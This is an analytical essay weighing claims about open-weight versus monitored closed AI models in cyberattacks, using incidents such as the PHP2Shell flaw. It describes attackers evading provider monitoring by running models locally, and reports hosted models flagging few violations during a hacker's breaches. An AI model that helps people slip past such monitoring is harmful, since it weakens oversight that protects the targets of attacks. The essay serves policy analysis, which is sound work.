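In early October, Nathan Lambert wrote that the people most worried about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction that these models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale. He expected them to be wrong. On October 30, he gave examples of the language he meant, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

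That disaster did not happen in October. Website owners shut down hundreds of sites as a precaution, and an attacker entered a sensitive network through its firewall, but both are familiar kinds of harm. The Chinese models Dream found on the attacker's server were DeepSeek and Kimi, so that case does not implicate GLM-5.3 either. Lambert also mentions that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. He rightly treats this as weak evidence of a change, because cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years.

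However, the October incidents do not directly test his remark about a leak of Mythos in April, because defenders had a head start of almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The PHP team did not begin urgent work on its flaw until August, so attackers with Mythos in April might have had six months to exploit the flaw before a fix existed. PHP's own scan with Mythos apparently did not reveal how serious the flaw was, which counts against this scenario. Still, an attacker can make many more attempts than a single scan does, and PHP2Shell is a good reason to doubt that a leak in April would have been "fine".

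Lambert partly accepts this. He now distinguishes a future in which technology companies have to work much harder from one in which public infrastructure goes down. An attack that used an open-weight model to shut down a hospital system or a power grid would clearly count against his view, if investigators could identify the model. A lasting rise in successful intrusions would be easier to observe but harder to attribute to open-weight models.

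### Do attackers avoid monitored models?

In June, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, called the release of GLM-5.2 the real emergency (Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). Weeks later, he took a position that at first seems to conflict with this, arguing that restrictions on closed or open models make people less safe (Saxe, 2026, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*).

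Both positions depend on monitoring. An attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record of methods and targets with the provider, and Saxe thinks this has deterred many attackers. An attacker can now avoid leaving that record by running GLM-5.2 on eight graphics processors in a warehouse. Saxe therefore thinks that denying defenders a monitored model such as Mythos is the wrong response. He would release closed models widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly.

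Saxe also wants US companies to release stronger open-weight models, which is harder to reconcile with the alarm about GLM-5.2. He admits that this would help attackers work unseen, but he considers that a smaller danger than having Chinese-controlled models run commands on servers across democratic countries.

The incidents are evidence against the idea that attackers avoid monitored models. The ransomware operator used hosted models in 133 sessions. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the Lawfare commentary that calls control unwinnable, describes a young man in Ethiopia who breached at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. He carelessly edited his CV, which included his full name, on the server he used for the attacks.

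These two cases are better evidence than the misuse reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can only cover people who used those companies' models. Investigators found both attackers through the attackers' own servers, where a private model would also have left traces. But attackers who leave their servers exposed probably worry less than others about being monitored, so Saxe may be right about the skilled groups that nobody catches.

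The evidence is mixed on his claim that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face while it was under attack. But Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme, and the PHP Foundation uses Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, so the restrictions did not keep the leading tools from the people who needed them most. PHP is well known and its foundation has staff, however, and a less prominent project might not have had access.

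Saxe also predicted that attackers would have their own breakthrough in automation, probably in 2026. VULONE's account suggests that a few already have. Most had not by June, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint. He told Axios that many AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were poor and that criminals lacked the skill to use models at scale (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Clear evidence that attackers were gaining more from AI than defenders would undermine Saxe's case for wide release. One sign would be a growing share of flaws exploited before a fix exists.

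### Is control unwinnable?

Uren, by contrast, cites the hacker in Ethiopia to argue that stricter safeguards would achieve little. He says a provider cannot see a user's intent, and that the hacker could now do the same work with a model on his own machine.

The October incidents support his view of attacks of this kind. Criminals who break in through a flaw from 2024 and a reused password do not need Mythos, so keeping it from them changes little. In the firewall operation, by contrast, the attacker had to prepare the exploit separately for different versions of the firewall's software and tested it in a laboratory first. The strongest models have been furthest ahead of the rest in this kind of specialised work, and a delay of some months could matter there.

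Uren's claim is about the eventual outcome, so a delay would not refute it. He would be wrong if downloadable models stopped catching up, or if the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep the most capable models closed and kept to that agreement. Saxe considers such an agreement unrealistic because the two countries have agreed on so little else.

### Does a head start help?

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all stress the danger of releasing the weights of capable models. AISI's central point is that a developer cannot take back published weights, which is true regardless of what happened in October. It is less clear how much damage follows. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that the model also helps defenders. Brockman had predicted a faster-growing threat.

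Those are claims about what attackers could do, and the tests of GLM-5.3 support them well. The October incidents add little evidence, because the clearest cases involved hosted models or left the model's role uncertain. Exposed servers can help show which models attackers actually use. If investigators keep finding such servers over the next year and attackers still mostly use hosted or older models, Anthropic and Brockman will have overestimated how much the release of GLM-5.3 changed. Lambert will have underestimated its effect if private copies of GLM-5.3 and its successors become common.

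PHP2Shell is also the best available evidence for giving defenders a head start. Defenders with leading models understood the flaw in August, and the first known attempt to exploit it came on October 17. Without their work, PHP's developers might have learned how dangerous the flaw was from an attack. However, the audits used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, so they support giving defenders capable models early more clearly than they support withholding Mythos from everyone else.

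Anthropic's argument would fail if defenders found flaws during the head start but users remained exposed when attackers caught up. This nearly happened with PHP. Amazon recorded the first attempted attack four days before the official release, while PHP's developers were still preparing the fix. Hundreds of thousands of servers were running versions that the release did not cover.
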